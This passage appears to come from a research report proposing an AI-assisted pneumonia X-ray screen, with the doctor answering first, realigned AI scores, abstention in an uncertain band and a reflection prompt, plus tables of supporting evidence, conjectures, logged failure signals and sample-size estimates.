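Before displaying any advice, the hospital records the doctors' answers and the AI's scores for several months. With four levels of doctor's confidence and five bands of AI score, there are 20 combinations. About 100 X-rays in each would show how common pneumonia is to within roughly 10 percentage points, so the hospital needs at least 2,000 X-rays. The screen then works as follows:

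1. The doctor looks at the X-ray and enters her probability of pneumonia, from 0% to 100%. She sees nothing from the AI yet, unless it detects an emergency such as a collapsed lung.
2. The system finds past X-rays with a similar rating and AI score, and displays the share that showed pneumonia. If she entered 30% and the AI's original score was 60%, she might see "Pneumonia: 80%".
3. If that share is between 45% and 55%, the screen reads "AI too uncertain to advise", with a button that reveals the number. On a random tenth of these X-rays, it shows the number anyway.
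4. If the doctor and the displayed score disagree, no prompt appears, because the disagreement already gives her a reason to look again. If they agree but at least a quarter of similar X-rays turned out the other way, the screen gives that figure and asks, "What finding would change your mind?" It does this for a random half of such cases.
5. The doctor enters her final probability on the same scale and decides whether to treat.

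None of the experiments in this section involved clinicians, so every step is an extrapolation, but some have more support than others.

| Design choice | Evidence | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor answers first | Realigned scores require it | That it is worth the time and the risk of clinging to a first answer |
| Realigned score | A proof, and a gain of 2 points in a card game | That it helps with X-rays |
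| No exaggeration | People can learn to discount inflated scores | That the harm would outweigh the short-term gain |
| Abstention | Self-rated experts accepted later advice more often | The 45–55% band, and the effect on less confident doctors |
| Button to reveal the score | Advice on request did no worse overall in face matching | That doctors will press it when they need to |
| Prompt after weak agreement | Showing advice only after disagreement misses shared errors | That the prompt catches them |
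| Immediate emergency alert | None from these experiments | All of it |

The prompt states how often similar cases turned out differently so that the doctor doesn't have to guess why it appeared.

The system also needs to log enough to show when it is failing:

| Logged measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Maximum alignment error of the displayed scores | It rises, so the scores no longer suit the doctors or the patients |
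| How often doctors adopt the AI's answer after disagreeing, when it is right and when it is wrong | Both rates rise or fall together |
| Accuracy on X-rays where the AI abstains | Doctors do better when the screen shows the number anyway |
| Final accuracy after weak agreement | It is no higher with the prompt than without it |
| AUC of the doctors' final probabilities | It falls after the prompt, even if average confidence looks more reasonable |
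| Acceptance of correct advice, by self-rated expertise | It declines over the months |
| Accuracy of first answers | It declines, which may mean that doctors are losing skill |

Some of these failures would take a long time to detect. If the prompt raised accuracy from 75% to 80%, the hospital would need about 1,100 X-rays with the prompt and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If only one X-ray in 20 met the conditions for a prompt, the hospital would have to take about 44,000 X-rays to collect those 2,200, which would take more than a year at 100 a day.
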